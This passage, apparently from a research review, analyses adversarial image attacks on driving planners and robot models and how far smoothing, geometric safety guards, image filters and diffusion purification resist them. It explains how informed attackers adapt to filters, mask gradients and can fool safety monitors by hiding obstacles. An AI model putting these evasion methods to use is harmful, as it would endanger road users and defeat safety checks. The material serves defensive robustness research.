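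$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. As *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) explains, the radius grows with the noise and with the winner's lead, and it limits the ℓ2 size of the change, the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes.

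That is a poor match for a pixel attack, which changes millions of values by a small amount each. Shifting all 4.3 million values of the front camera's image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 65. If the noise has a standard deviation of a quarter of the full brightness range, and the winner gets 99% of the votes and the runner-up 1%, the guaranteed radius is 0.58. DiffusionDrive shrinks the images before using them, which reduces the attack pattern's ℓ2 size, but it can still be about 20. Guaranteeing the choice against every pattern of that size would take noise strong enough to hide the road in the image.

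With thousands of candidates, a planner's votes may also scatter over near-identical paths and leave no clear winner, so a designer would have to group the candidates first. Averaging the paths instead of voting has the same fault as single-path planners. At its normal speed, DiffusionDrive would make only about two decisions a second if it processed 20 noisy copies of each image one after another.

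Nobody appears to have published a test of randomized smoothing on a camera-based driving planner under attack. The nearest work concerns trajectory predictors, which use other road users' recorded positions to forecast how they will move. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) attacked a vehicle's past motion, added noise to that motion and averaged 20 predictions. They measured the average distance between the predicted and actual paths.

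For one predictor on roundabout data, the smallest attack raised the error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Adding noise to the positions reduced the error under attack to 1.41 metres, but raised the error without an attack to 0.34 metres. Training with noise on the vehicle's control inputs did better, with an error of 0.49 metres under attack. Without that training, the strongest setting of the same kind of noise raised the error under attack to 10.6 metres, which was worse than having no defence. On a second dataset, smoothing barely helped this predictor against the largest attack. Schumann and colleagues call the improvement consistent, but it depends heavily on the type of noise, the model and the training.

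*TrajRS* (2026) goes further by calculating guaranteed radii for pedestrian trajectory predictors. Its input is again recorded motion, a short series of positions, so the mismatch with millions of pixels does not arise.

### A check after the scoring head

A geometric check leaves the scores alone and blocks a dangerous path after the planner has chosen it. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, give a good example of the arithmetic. For an obstacle on the planned path that is moving in the same direction, their guard requires a gap of at least

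$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_o^2}{2a_o} + v\,\delta$$

where $v$ and $v_o$ are the speeds of the car and the obstacle, $a$ and $a_o$ their braking rates, and $\delta$ the delay before the brakes act. Suppose the car is doing 15 metres per second and the van 10, both can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the delay is 0.2 seconds. The required gap is 13.4 metres. If the van is 12 metres ahead, the guard brakes, whatever the scoring head preferred.

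But the guard depends on an accurate position for the van. If an altered image causes the detector to miss the van or place it 30 metres ahead, the same calculation will allow the same path into the van. An attacker who knows about the guard can also include it in the attack objective and search for a pattern that both changes the planner's choice and hides the van.

GTRS-Dense gives some evidence of this risk. It has a learned collision head, but its collision rate still more than tripled under DERAIL. This result does not cover geometric checks, but a geometric check that took its positions from the same feature map would depend on the same corrupted information.

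Patiño Idarraga and colleagues partly avoid the problem. They attached their guard to TransFuser v6, a driving model that uses cameras, laser scans and radar. The guard relies mostly on the model's own outputs, but it also uses radar to find solid objects on the planned path. In one simulated scene, the model treated a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it, but the guard stopped the car because the radar detected the wall.

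On unfamiliar versions of test routes, the guard raised the share of routes completed cleanly from 71% to 81%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the car drove too slowly on 92% of routes, up from 72%. The guard can only slow or restrict the car, not find a better path than the planner's. It also relies on the model's perception for red lights. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues did not test it against an image attack.

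*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) adds a check to the DiffusionDrive planner. The check takes the highest-scoring path, makes variants with slightly different headings, speeds and sideways positions, and adds the second- and third-ranked paths. It then rates them all using a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and the car follows the one rated safest. Of 12,146 ordinary NAVSIM scenes, the number with a PDM score of zero fell from 653 to 340.

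Nearly all of the gain came from staying on the road. Departures from the road fell from 448 to 154, while the no-collision score rose from 98.2 to 98.3 out of 100. Sural and Rajkumar also changed the training, so the check's contribution is unknown. The pattern makes sense, though, because the road edges come from a stored map, while the other vehicles' positions come from the network's predictions.

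That difference could matter a great deal under an image attack. Altering the camera feed does not change a stored map, so the check might catch many off-road paths, provided the car does not rely on the same cameras to locate itself on the map. The predicted vehicles have no such protection. If the attack has pushed all three top-ranked paths into danger, small variations on the best of them may not include a safe one. Sural and Rajkumar ran no attacks, so all of this is untested.

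### How independent the check has to be

Safety engineers have long paired a complicated controller with a simple, verifiable backup. *Perception Simplex* (2022) applies this idea to driving: a separate layer looks for obstacles and overrides the driving system if that system has missed one the car might hit. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the layer as using laser scans and a conventional algorithm with no learned parts. The layer is guaranteed to detect any obstacle whose height $y$ at distance $x$ satisfies $y \ge kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor. If $k$ were 0.02 and $b$ were 0.3 metres, it would detect everything at least 0.9 metres tall at a distance of 30 metres. The detection distance sets a maximum speed from which the car can always stop in time.

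Altering the camera images does not affect this detector, but its only response is a full stop, which makes the car jerky and overcautious. Bansal and colleagues want to soften this response by giving the safety layer some learned information, such as the position of the lane. Safety standards normally forbid this, but Bansal and colleagues allow it if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection feeds into the other. That rule is sensible for accidental faults but deserves more caution against an attacker, because two functions can meet it and still use the same cameras, so one altered image could mislead both.

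Data from a second sensor must reach the check without passing through the attacked network. Adding the sensor to the planner's own input is not enough. The image attack by Zeng and colleagues usually succeeded against TransFuser, even though that model also uses laser scans.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) states the requirement exactly for a different system, the control of mobile phone networks. Suppose an attacker can falsify any $q$ of the measurements that a safety monitor uses. With no measurement noise, the monitor can keep its guarantee only if the remaining measurements still determine whether the system is safe after any $2q$ are removed. Otherwise the attacker can make a safe situation and an unsafe one produce identical readings, and no monitor can tell them apart.

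Suppose a car's only camera shows an empty lane while its only radar detects a van. The check cannot determine which is right if the attacker could have reached either sensor. But if the designer knows that the attacker can reach only the camera, the check can rely on the radar. Al-Eryani found a similar effect in the phone network, where having three measurements the attacker could not reach raised the number of falsified measurements the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

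A cautious check could brake whenever either sensor reports danger. That prevents the collision, but it lets the attacker stop the car at will by making the camera report a van that isn't there.

The comparison is limited because Al-Eryani's attacker can write any value into a measurement, while a pixel attack of 8/255 leaves a van in the image visible to a person. A camera-based check might therefore work in principle, if its detector were robust enough. Building such a detector is the same unsolved problem as building a robust planner, though perhaps an easier version, since the check only has to find obstacles. A patch, however, can cover part of the van with anything, which destroys real information at least within the patch's area.

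No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tried a geometric check on a learned driving planner under image attack. The set-up in *AD²* (2026) comes close, since it attacks the cameras of complete driving systems in a simulator and leaves their other sensors untouched, but its proposed defence flags attacked images and does not check the geometry of the path. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also attacks complete driving systems and recommends more research into the features of individual systems that affect their robustness.

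Monitors can miss many unsafe paths even when they only have to recognise them. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for a driving model that puts its reasoning into words. The conventional safety monitors flagged between zero and four of nine unsafe trajectories. Nine is a tiny sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that a check will work just because its rules are simple.

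## Do image filters stop an attack that was not designed for them?

An image filter is the easiest defence to add to a driving planner because it changes only the camera images, not the trained network. Attackers who don't know about the filter are the easiest to defend against. They compute the attack pattern on the unprotected planner, and the filter then alters the attacked image before it reaches the planner. Bouzidi and colleagues tested three common filters against this kind of attack, in what appears to be the only such test on generative driving planners.

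### What each filter does to the pattern

Colour jitter makes small random changes to an image's brightness, contrast and colour balance. If it cuts the contrast by a tenth, a pattern that raised a pixel by 8 steps out of 255 still raises it by about 7, so nearly all of the pattern survives. Jitter may still help if the attacker tuned the pattern to one exact image, because the network may react to the pattern less once the rest of the image changes.

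Spatial smoothing acts directly on the attack's pattern by blurring the image, replacing each pixel with the average, or sometimes the median, of the pixels in a small block around it. If an attack raises five pixels in a three-by-three block by 8 and lowers the other four by 8, the block's average changes by less than 1. If it raises all nine by 8, the average also rises by 8, and smoothing removes none of the change. Smoothing also removes real detail. A three-by-three average dims a distant lane marking two pixels wide from a brightness of 200 to 160 on a road of brightness 80.

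Gaussian noise changes every pixel value by a separate random amount. The attack pattern stays in the image, so noise helps only if it disturbs the network's response to the pattern more than its response to the road. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that control simulated machines, found that noise recovered less performance than median filtering or JPEG compression. The paper's explanation is that noise does not target the attack specifically and can also corrupt pixels that matter for the task.

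### DERAIL after filtering

Bouzidi and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each front-camera image, with the usual budget of 8/255. They then filtered all three camera views, including the two side views that the attack had not changed. Each cell below gives the PDM score and the collision rate.

| Planner | No attack | Attack, no filter | Colour jitter | Smoothing | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
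| DiffusionDrive | 0.93, 0.9% | 0.39, 44.3% | 0.50, 36.7% | 0.62, 27.2% | 0.55, 34.5% |
| GTRS-DP | 0.76, 14.7% | 0.20, 54.1% | 0.22, 53.5% | 0.21, 54.7% | 0.26, 53.3% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.80, 13.8% | 0.28, 44.6% | 0.32, 41.5% | 0.30, 42.4% | 0.31, 42.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.82, 11.1% | 0.44, 37.3% | 0.43, 37.6% | 0.44, 38.8% | 0.40, 41.2% |

Smoothing helps DiffusionDrive but does not protect it. The attack added 43.4 percentage points to the collision rate, and smoothing removed 17.1 of them, or about two fifths. Smoothing removed about three quarters of the road departures that the attack added, cutting the rate from 26.4% to 7.9% of scenes, compared with 1.6% without an attack. But under attack, the smoothed planner still crashes about thirty times as often as it normally does.

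The GTRS planners barely recovered. The largest drop in collisions came with colour jitter on GTRS-Aug, which cut the rate by 3 percentage points, a tenth of what the attack had added. Bouzidi and colleagues write that GTRS-DP shows virtually no recovery under any filter, which is right for collisions, but noise cut its off-road rate from 51.7% to 39.8%. Its score rose only from 0.20 to 0.26, presumably because the car still crashed in many of the scenes where it now stayed on the road. On GTRS-Dense, the collision rate was slightly higher with each of the three filters than with none.

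Bouzidi and colleagues stress that the attack success rate stayed at 100% for every planner and every filter. But any fall in score counts as a success, so the rate stayed at 100% for DiffusionDrive even though smoothing raised its score under attack by more than half.

### How far to trust these numbers

The test was probably small. Its undefended scores are identical to those in the comparison of left, front and right cameras, where every success rate is a multiple of 10%, so both tests probably used the same ten driving logs. Based on the scene counts that Bouzidi and colleagues give for the full test set, ten logs hold only a few hundred scenes, and scenes from the same drive resemble each other. Differences of one to four percentage points between filters may well be due to chance, including the apparent harm that noise does to GTRS-Dense. DiffusionDrive's recovery is too large to dismiss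 as chance.

A more serious gap is that Bouzidi and colleagues do not report how strong the filters were, or whether the smoothing used an average or a median. A very light blur would explain the GTRS results, which then would not be evidence about blurring in general. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, sets out three strengths of Gaussian blur and three of JPEG compression. Testing GTRS-DP across a similar range would show whether a stronger filter protects it or erases the road before it erases the attack pattern.

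Bouzidi and colleagues also did not filter unattacked images, so we don't know how the filters affect normal driving. This makes the results under attack harder to interpret, because a filter can weaken the pattern but also degrade the road image the planner uses, and the two effects may cancel. If noise alone makes GTRS-Dense crash more often, the 41.2% could hide a reduction in the attack's effect.

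Fu and colleagues measured these drops in score for other planners on the same benchmark. A blur with a radius of 4 pixels lowered the scores of eleven versions of existing planners by 1.5 to 5.3 points out of 100. Halving the brightness, a much cruder change than colour jitter, lowered one planner's score by 9 points and the others' by 0.5 to 2.4. Very strong JPEG compression lowered scores by 0.2 to 6.6 points.

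Losing a few points in ordinary driving matters because the filter would run on every image, and attacks are presumably rare. Suppose smoothing lowers DiffusionDrive's score by 3 points in ordinary driving and raises it under attack by the 23 points observed. The average score then rises only if more than about one scene in nine is attacked. Average score is a poor guide to safety, and an owner might accept slightly worse driving for some protection against crashes. But the protection is limited, because the planner still crashed in more than a quarter of the attacked scenes with smoothing.

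There is also only weak evidence that filters make up for some of their drawbacks by cleaning up ordinary bad images. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added random noise, fog and extreme lighting to the camera images of Alpamayo R1, a large driving model that explains its decisions in words. They tried six standard filters and found only marginal improvements, none of them statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

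Retraining could remove much of the performance loss that filters cause. When Fu and colleagues trained a planner on a mixture of clean, blurred and darkened images, its average loss under blur and darkness fell from 2.2 points to 0.4, with no loss on clean images. A manufacturer that planned to smooth every image could likewise train the planner on smoothed images. Bouzidi and colleagues tested their filters on planners that, as far as they report, had not been trained for them.

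### Why did only DiffusionDrive recover?

Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the patterns against GTRS-DP lie in parts of the feature space that the filters do not affect. This explanation mostly restates the result, and they did not measure anything that would test it. Several more specific explanations are possible.

Input resolution doesn't obviously explain why smoothing helped DiffusionDrive more than the GTRS planners. The three camera views together measure about 3,100 by 840 pixels after cropping. DiffusionDrive shrinks them to 1,024 by 256, roughly threefold in each direction, while the GTRS planners apparently shrink them to 2,048 by 512, about 1.6-fold. (Bouzidi and colleagues give the smaller size for all four planners in one place and the larger one for GTRS in another, but Li and colleagues also list 2,048 by 512 for GTRS-Dense.) An attack pattern that has to survive threefold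 shrinking can't rely on the finest detail, so a light blur of the camera image should weaken it less. Smoothing should therefore have helped the GTRS planners more. This reasoning may fail if the software shrinks images by skipping pixels, or if the filter came after the shrinking.

The planners also use different image networks, ResNet-34 in DiffusionDrive and the larger VoVNet-99 in the GTRS family. One network may respond more to coarse patterns that filters leave intact. This would be fairly easy to test, because *SimScale* (2025) reports results for both DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Dense with a ResNet-34. Running the same filters on that pair would remove one of the differences between the planners.

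I find a third explanation more plausible for GTRS-Aug, namely that the attack is much stronger than it needs to be.

When Bouzidi and colleagues halved the pixel budget on that planner and recomputed the pattern, the collision rate fell from 51% to 45%, which eliminated about a seventh of the collisions the attack had added. At a quarter of the budget, the rate was still well over twice normal. By this measure, a filter that removed half of the pattern would look almost useless, and the three filters tested on GTRS-Aug look about as ineffective. A filter would have to remove well over three quarters of the pattern to bring collisions near normal. Nobody has published the same sweep for DiffusionDrive, so it is unclear whether weakening the attack on that planner would prevent a larger share of the added collisions.

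The filters may also do more harm to planners that choose from a fixed list. Fu and colleagues took a planner that generates its path by diffusion and gave it an output stage that picks from a discrete vocabulary of actions, changing nothing else. The drop in its score under blur grew by 23 points. This is only weak evidence, because the altered planner also scored 13 points worse on clean images and is not a GTRS model. But if blur harms GTRS planners even a fraction as much, that harm could hide a substantial recovery from the attack.

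No experiment has separated these explanations. Results from other fields suggest that the GTRS planners are unusual, because simple filters often work well against attacks that were not designed for them. *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack on models that find the right place to click on a computer screen. Mild JPEG compression or a light blur cut its success rate from 75% to below 21% on one model, and from 73% to below 17% on another. On clean images, the filters lowered the first model's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points and the second's by less than one.

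### Attacks that do not look like noise

Smoothing and compression rely on the attack pattern being finer than the details the planner needs to detect. An attacker who doesn't know which of these filters is in use can still evade it by making changes that resemble ordinary features of the scene, such as shadows or damp patches on the road.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRAGE, an attack that was not designed to evade image filters. It targets MapTR, a model that turns six camera images into a map of the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around the car. MapTR does not plan a path, but planners rely on maps like this to stay on the road.

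MIRAGE creates its attack images with an image generator trained on driving scenes. An encoder compresses each camera image into a code. The attack adds a small change $\delta_z$ to the code, then mixes in random noise, as DiffusionDrive does with its anchors. The generator removes the noise and turns the code back into an image. It runs only the last 6 of its 20 denoising steps, which keeps the image close to the original, and it receives the true road layout as a constraint, so the lanes stay where they were. The attack then runs MapTR on the new image and uses the gradient of its output to adjust $\delta_z$. After 30 rounds, the result is the same street with different shading and texture. An optional term steers the changes towards a text description, such as "a wet road surface".

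Wang and colleagues compared MIRAGE with an ordinary pixel attack and with a patch beside the road, on 100 scenes. This table gives the average number of road boundaries MapTR detected per scene under attacks meant to hide them. Without an attack, MapTR detected 8.14.

| Attack | No filter | JPEG compression | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 |
| Roadside patch | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 |
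| MIRAGE | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 |

The median filter restored 81% of the boundaries that the pixel attack had hidden, but only 36% of those hidden by MIRAGE. JPEG compression restored 54% and 19%, respectively. Wang and colleagues describe the pixel attack's counts after filtering as "essentially back to clean", which is fair for the median filter but not for JPEG. They also purified the images with a diffusion model, which restored far more after the pixel attack than after MIRAGE.

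MIRAGE probably survives filtering because its changes are spread smoothly over the road surface, where a median filter has nothing to cancel. Larger changes don't explain the result, since the image-quality figure that Wang and colleagues report implies a typical change of about 8/255 per pixel, while their pixel attack could change every pixel by up to 25/255.

MIRAGE also made MapTR detect road edges that did not exist, which the pixel attack and the patch failed to do. It raised the average number of detected edges from 8.97 to 10.89. JPEG compression left the number at 10.76 and the median filter left it at 10.29, so most of the false edges remained.

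These counts are limited evidence of protection because they do not measure whether the boundaries MapTR recovered were in the right places. The comparison also lacks results for unattacked images that were filtered and for unattacked images that went through the generator, so some of the damage credited to MIRAGE might come from the regeneration itself. Wang and colleagues used one generator and one mapping model, and they report no results with filters for the path planner they ran on MapTR's output. Without filters, that planner crossed a road boundary in 52% of scenes under MIRAGE and 55% under the pixel attack.

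Two smaller tests of MIRAGE came closer to real driving, though neither involved filters. Wang and colleagues fed the altered images to VAD, an older end-to-end planner whose weights they had not used to create them. MIRAGE moved VAD's planned path by 0.54 metres on average, only slightly more than the pixel attack's 0.46. They also chalked the main shapes of a MIRAGE pattern onto a closed road and drove over it with a camera rig. MapTR then missed a lane divider it had detected before. This test covered only one stretch of road, but it is some evidence that the attack can work outside digital images.

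The second example is an attack on robot arms. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents DURA, which produces a patch that looks like an ordinary picture. DURA starts from a harmless image, adds noise to the image's compressed code, and removes the noise over 200 steps. At each step it nudges the code towards a picture that makes the robot perform an action of the attacker's choice, such as standing still. It also pulls the code part of the way back towards the harmless original, which keeps the patch looking natural. If the attacker has the weights of the robot's model, DURA computes the nudge from a gradient. Otherwise it estimates the nudge by trying many slightly different patches and observing the robot's actions.

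Han and colleagues count an attack as successful if the robot fails its task. When the attacker had access to the model's weights, DURA succeeded every time on both models tested, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. Without an attack, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time, and a harmless patch in the same position raised this to 39.5%. In one set of tasks, even a patch covering 2% of the image succeeded 77% of the time, and one covering 5% succeeded 99% of the time.

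Image filters did little to stop the DURA attack. Under JPEG compression at quality 10 out of 100, which visibly degrades an image, DURA still succeeded in 90% of attempts on OpenVLA and 100% on π0-FAST. With added noise or fewer colour levels, it succeeded in 98 to 100% of attempts.

The 90% figure may overstate the patch's effect, because such heavy compression could make the robot fail on its own, and that failure would still count as a successful attack. Han and colleagues compare their results with failure rates of 23% and 14%, which match the robots' failure rates on unfiltered images. They also recorded how often the robot performed the specific action the attacker wanted. This partly answers the objection, because under most filters the rate stayed close to its level without a filter. It fell furthest on OpenVLA under the strongest compression, the same condition that produced the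 90% figure. The results for noise and milder compression are therefore better evidence that the patch survives filtering.

JPEG compression does stop some patch attacks on robot arms. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an attack that adjusts its patch by gradient steps. Compression at quality 50 to 60 or below, approximately, cut the attack's success rate to 0 to 12% in three of four task groups. In the fourth group, Long, the rate levelled off at 16 to 21% even at quality 10. DURA's smoother, more natural-looking patch is a likely reason for the difference, but the two attacks targeted different kinds of robot model, and nobody has tested both on the same model.

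## Do image filters still help when the attacker plans for them?

In the filter test on driving planners, the attacker had the planner's weights but did not know about the filter in front of it. This is unlikely in practice, because a blur is a few lines of code in the same software that holds the weights, and someone who obtains the weights will probably obtain the filter too. A fair test of a filter therefore needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

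Bouzidi and colleagues did not test an attack designed to get past the filters, so their results probably understate the harm such an attack could do. This matters most for DiffusionDrive, the only planner that smoothing clearly helped.

### How to attack through a filter

Write $f$ for the planner, $g$ for the filter and $L$ for the quantity the attacker wants to increase. An unaware attacker looks for a pattern $\delta$ that raises $L(f(I+\delta))$, and the filter then changes the attacked image. An informed attacker puts the filter into the search:

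$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(g(I+\delta))\big)$$

If the filter has a usable gradient, the attacker can leave the rest of the attack unchanged. With a three-by-three average, each camera pixel contributes to nine blurred pixels, and its gradient is the average of theirs. Two adjacent pixels share six of those nine, so their gradients usually have the same sign and the attack pushes both in the same direction. This produces broad light and dark areas instead of fine speckle. The blur may still weaken the attack because it leaves the attacker fewer useful patterns to choose from.

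JPEG compression is harder for an attacker to plan for because it rounds. It splits the image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of some step. Suppose the step is 20 and a wave has strength 43, which JPEG rounds to 40. Raising the strength to 48 has no effect, since 48 also rounds to 40, but raising it to 51 gives 60, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 20. An informed attacker wants to find the waves near such a threshold, but the gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which changes would help.

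Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a simple way round this. The attacker runs the real filter to get the filtered image, then computes the gradient as if the filter had changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}$$

This works because a useful filter leaves the image looking much the same. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out. The attacker must still compute the filtered image with the real filter. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation there too, the attack became much weaker or failed.

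When a filter is random, as with Gaussian noise or colour jitter, a pattern tuned to one draw may fail on the next, so the attacker also has to average the gradient over several draws at every step. Designers of printed patches also average over random rotations and sizes.

None of this would be hard to add to DERAIL. The attack already computes gradients through the cropping, joining and shrinking of the camera images, and an averaging blur is a similar step. Using ten random draws per step would raise the time for each image from one or two seconds to perhaps ten or twenty, which hardly matters for a pattern computed beforehand.

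### Defences that only hide the gradient

A defence can do well in tests because it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, even though harmful patterns are still there to find. This is called gradient masking, and an example from image classification shows how misleading it can be. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, placed Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, in front of a classifier. They then attacked the pair with the usual budget of 8/255 in several ways:

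| How the attack treated Hyperprior | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| no attack | 78.7% |
| ignored it | 27.2% |
| followed its true gradient | 78.7% |
| computed the gradient as if it changed nothing | 3.2% |
| used the gradient of a network trained to imitate it | 0.02% |

An evaluator who ran only the attack in the third row would report a perfect defence. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers in a longer version of that attack, the attack worked about as well, so the true gradient was useless to the attacker.

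Hyperprior shows two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. An attack that ignores the defence beat one that has full access to it. A larger budget should also make an attack much more successful, but doubling it to 16/255 lowered accuracy under the longer true-gradient attack only to 77.8%. Other signs are that random guessing finds harmful patterns where the gradient finds none, or that one large step works better than many small ones. The precomputed pattern that beat DERAIL's per-image patterns on GTRS-DP is a similar sign, even though that planner had no defence.

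Gradient masking was common in published defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference whose designers argued, without proof, that the methods withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The six included a set of image transformations, and accuracy under attack fell to 0% when these were the only defence.

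Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but this did not solve the problem. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, found that few defences designed to withstand adaptive attacks succeeded. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen defences they studied, although the designers of each had tried to test it adaptively. They chose the thirteen to illustrate a range of strategies, so this does not mean that every defence fails. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing because each defence needs an attack fitted to it.

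An adaptive test can therefore prove that a filter fails, but a filter that passes has only survived the attacks someone thought to try.

### The nearest test is on a robot arm

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive test of a filter on a generative driving planner. Work on other driving systems has a similar gap. *AD²*, which proposes a detector for attacked camera images, assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. It argues that an informed attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals to disturb the camera in the right way. That is reasonable for an attacker who interferes with the camera from outside, but it doesn't apply to DERAIL's attacker, who writes exact pixel values into the camera feed.

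The closest evidence comes from *DRIFT*, by Hoseong Tae and Jong-Seok Lee, which attacks a robot arm with a sticker. Their main target is π0, a robot model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a short series of movements. Like DiffusionDrive, it starts from noise. It uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a direction of change, called a velocity, and follows it in small steps:

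$$A_{k+1} = A_k + \tfrac{1}{10}\,v(A_k, o)$$

Here $A_0$ is pure noise, $o$ is what the robot observes, $v$ is the predicted velocity, and $A_{10}$ is the finished movement.

The sticker covers about 2% of the image from the robot's wrist camera. Tae and Lee optimised it to change the velocity as much as possible at only the first of the ten steps, and the error carries through the rest. Targeting the first three or five steps together weakened the attack, because the steps pull the pattern in conflicting directions. They used the same sticker for every task and scene.

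Attack success here means the share of normally achievable tasks that the robot fails to complete under attack. Without a filter, the sticker succeeded 99.8% of the time on π0. In the trials examined closely, the robot closed its gripper almost immediately, long before reaching the object. A sticker of random colours succeeded only 3.7% of the time, so nearly all of the effect comes from the pattern.

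Tae and Lee then compressed the images at five JPEG qualities from 95 down to 10. At quality 75 and above, the sticker still succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases on two of the four task groups and in 38 to 94% on a third. Only stronger compression largely blocked the attack on those groups. The robot still completed 71 to 100% of its tasks on compressed images without the sticker. They measured attack success relative to that baseline, so compression alone does not explain the robot's failures.

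The exception was the long tasks, where attack success never fell below 16%. The pattern may explain only part of this. Without compression, the random sticker made the robot fail 9% of the long tasks, compared with 5% or less in each of the other groups. Long tasks offer more chances to fail, and compression can't uncover the part of the view that a sticker hides.

For the adaptive test, Tae and Lee included JPEG compression at quality 50 in the attack's optimisation, and attack success rose from 2% to 28.7%. The filter did not guarantee protection, since the informed attacker still stopped more than a quarter of the tasks. But it greatly reduced the harm, since the attack succeeded nearly every time without it.

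The 28.7% is a minimum, because it comes from one attack at one quality setting, and Tae and Lee do not report how they handled JPEG's rounding or whether a longer search would have done better. They also don't specify which robot model or task group the figure applies to, though the model is probably π0.

### Pixel attackers have more room to adapt

A sticker that covers 2% of one image and has to work in every scene gives an attacker little freedom. But DERAIL's pixel attacker can change every value in the front camera's image and choose a new pattern each time. Tests on other systems suggest that a pixel attacker who planned for the filter would recover much more of the attack's lost strength than a sticker attacker would.

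*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that looks at a web page and picks the product a user asked for from five photos. The attacker changes each pixel value in a wrong product's photo by up to 64/255 to make the agent pick it. Räber and colleagues tested JPEG compression applied before an image classifier, against changes of up to 8/255. The next table gives the share of correct answers under attack, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

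| System | Filter | Attacker unaware of the filter | Attacker informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| web-shopping agent | JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| web-shopping agent | random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| image classifier | JPEG | 60.8% | 0.2% |

The classifier scored 70.3% on compressed images without an attack, so JPEG looked like an excellent defence only against an attacker who hadn't planned for it. The gap for the shopping agent is smaller partly because the attacker who didn't know about the defence had already prepared for the compression that websites commonly apply. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier test on such an agent, in which JPEG cut attack success from 93.3% to 21.6%, and an attack that accounted for JPEG raised it to 53.3%.

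Keeping the filter's settings secret gives some protection, but an attacker can prepare for a range of settings. Lin and colleagues had a model answer questions about text in photos, and attacked it at 8/255 with patterns built to survive JPEG at qualities of 60 to 95. A filter at quality 20, well below that range, kept accuracy at 66.9%. When they added one pattern built for qualities of 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 57.1%. That was still far above the 22.8% without a filter, so not knowing the setting made the attack less effective.

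These results make it risky to count on DiffusionDrive's recovery under smoothing. An averaging blur is easier to attack through than JPEG because the blur has an ordinary gradient. It is unknown how much of the recovery would survive an attacker who plans for the blur.

### Regenerating the image with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification is a more ambitious filter that adds enough random noise to mask the attack pattern, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and produce a clean image. The noise step works the way DiffusionDrive adds noise to its anchors. Because the diffusion model has learned what ordinary images look like, it should fill in ordinary detail and leave out the attacker's pattern.

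Adding too little noise leaves part of the attack pattern in place, while adding too much also erases the scene. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as they added noise, while accuracy under attack rose. On a road, noise erases small things first, which could include a distant cyclist, and the model might fill the gap with plausible empty tarmac.

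DiffPure, the best-known purifier, shows how much a defence's reported strength can depend on the attack used to test it. Li, Sun and colleagues compared successive attacks on it, all limited to pixel changes of up to 8/255, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photos. Without an attack, the classifier behind DiffPure was right about 90% of the time.

| Attack on DiffPure | Classifier's accuracy |
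|---|---|
| gradient computed with an approximation of the purifier | 81.4% |
| the original evaluation, 2022 | 71.3% |
| two improved attacks, 2023 | 53.5% and 51.1% |
| Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024 | 45.8% |

The approximation that defeated Hyperprior was the weakest attack on DiffPure, which illustrates why each defence needs its own attack. Attacking DiffPure effectively required the full gradient through all of its denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and an average over many random draws. Li, Sun and colleagues used 200 attack steps with 20 draws at each, or 4,000 passes through the purifier per image. Doubling the number of steps or draws made no further difference.

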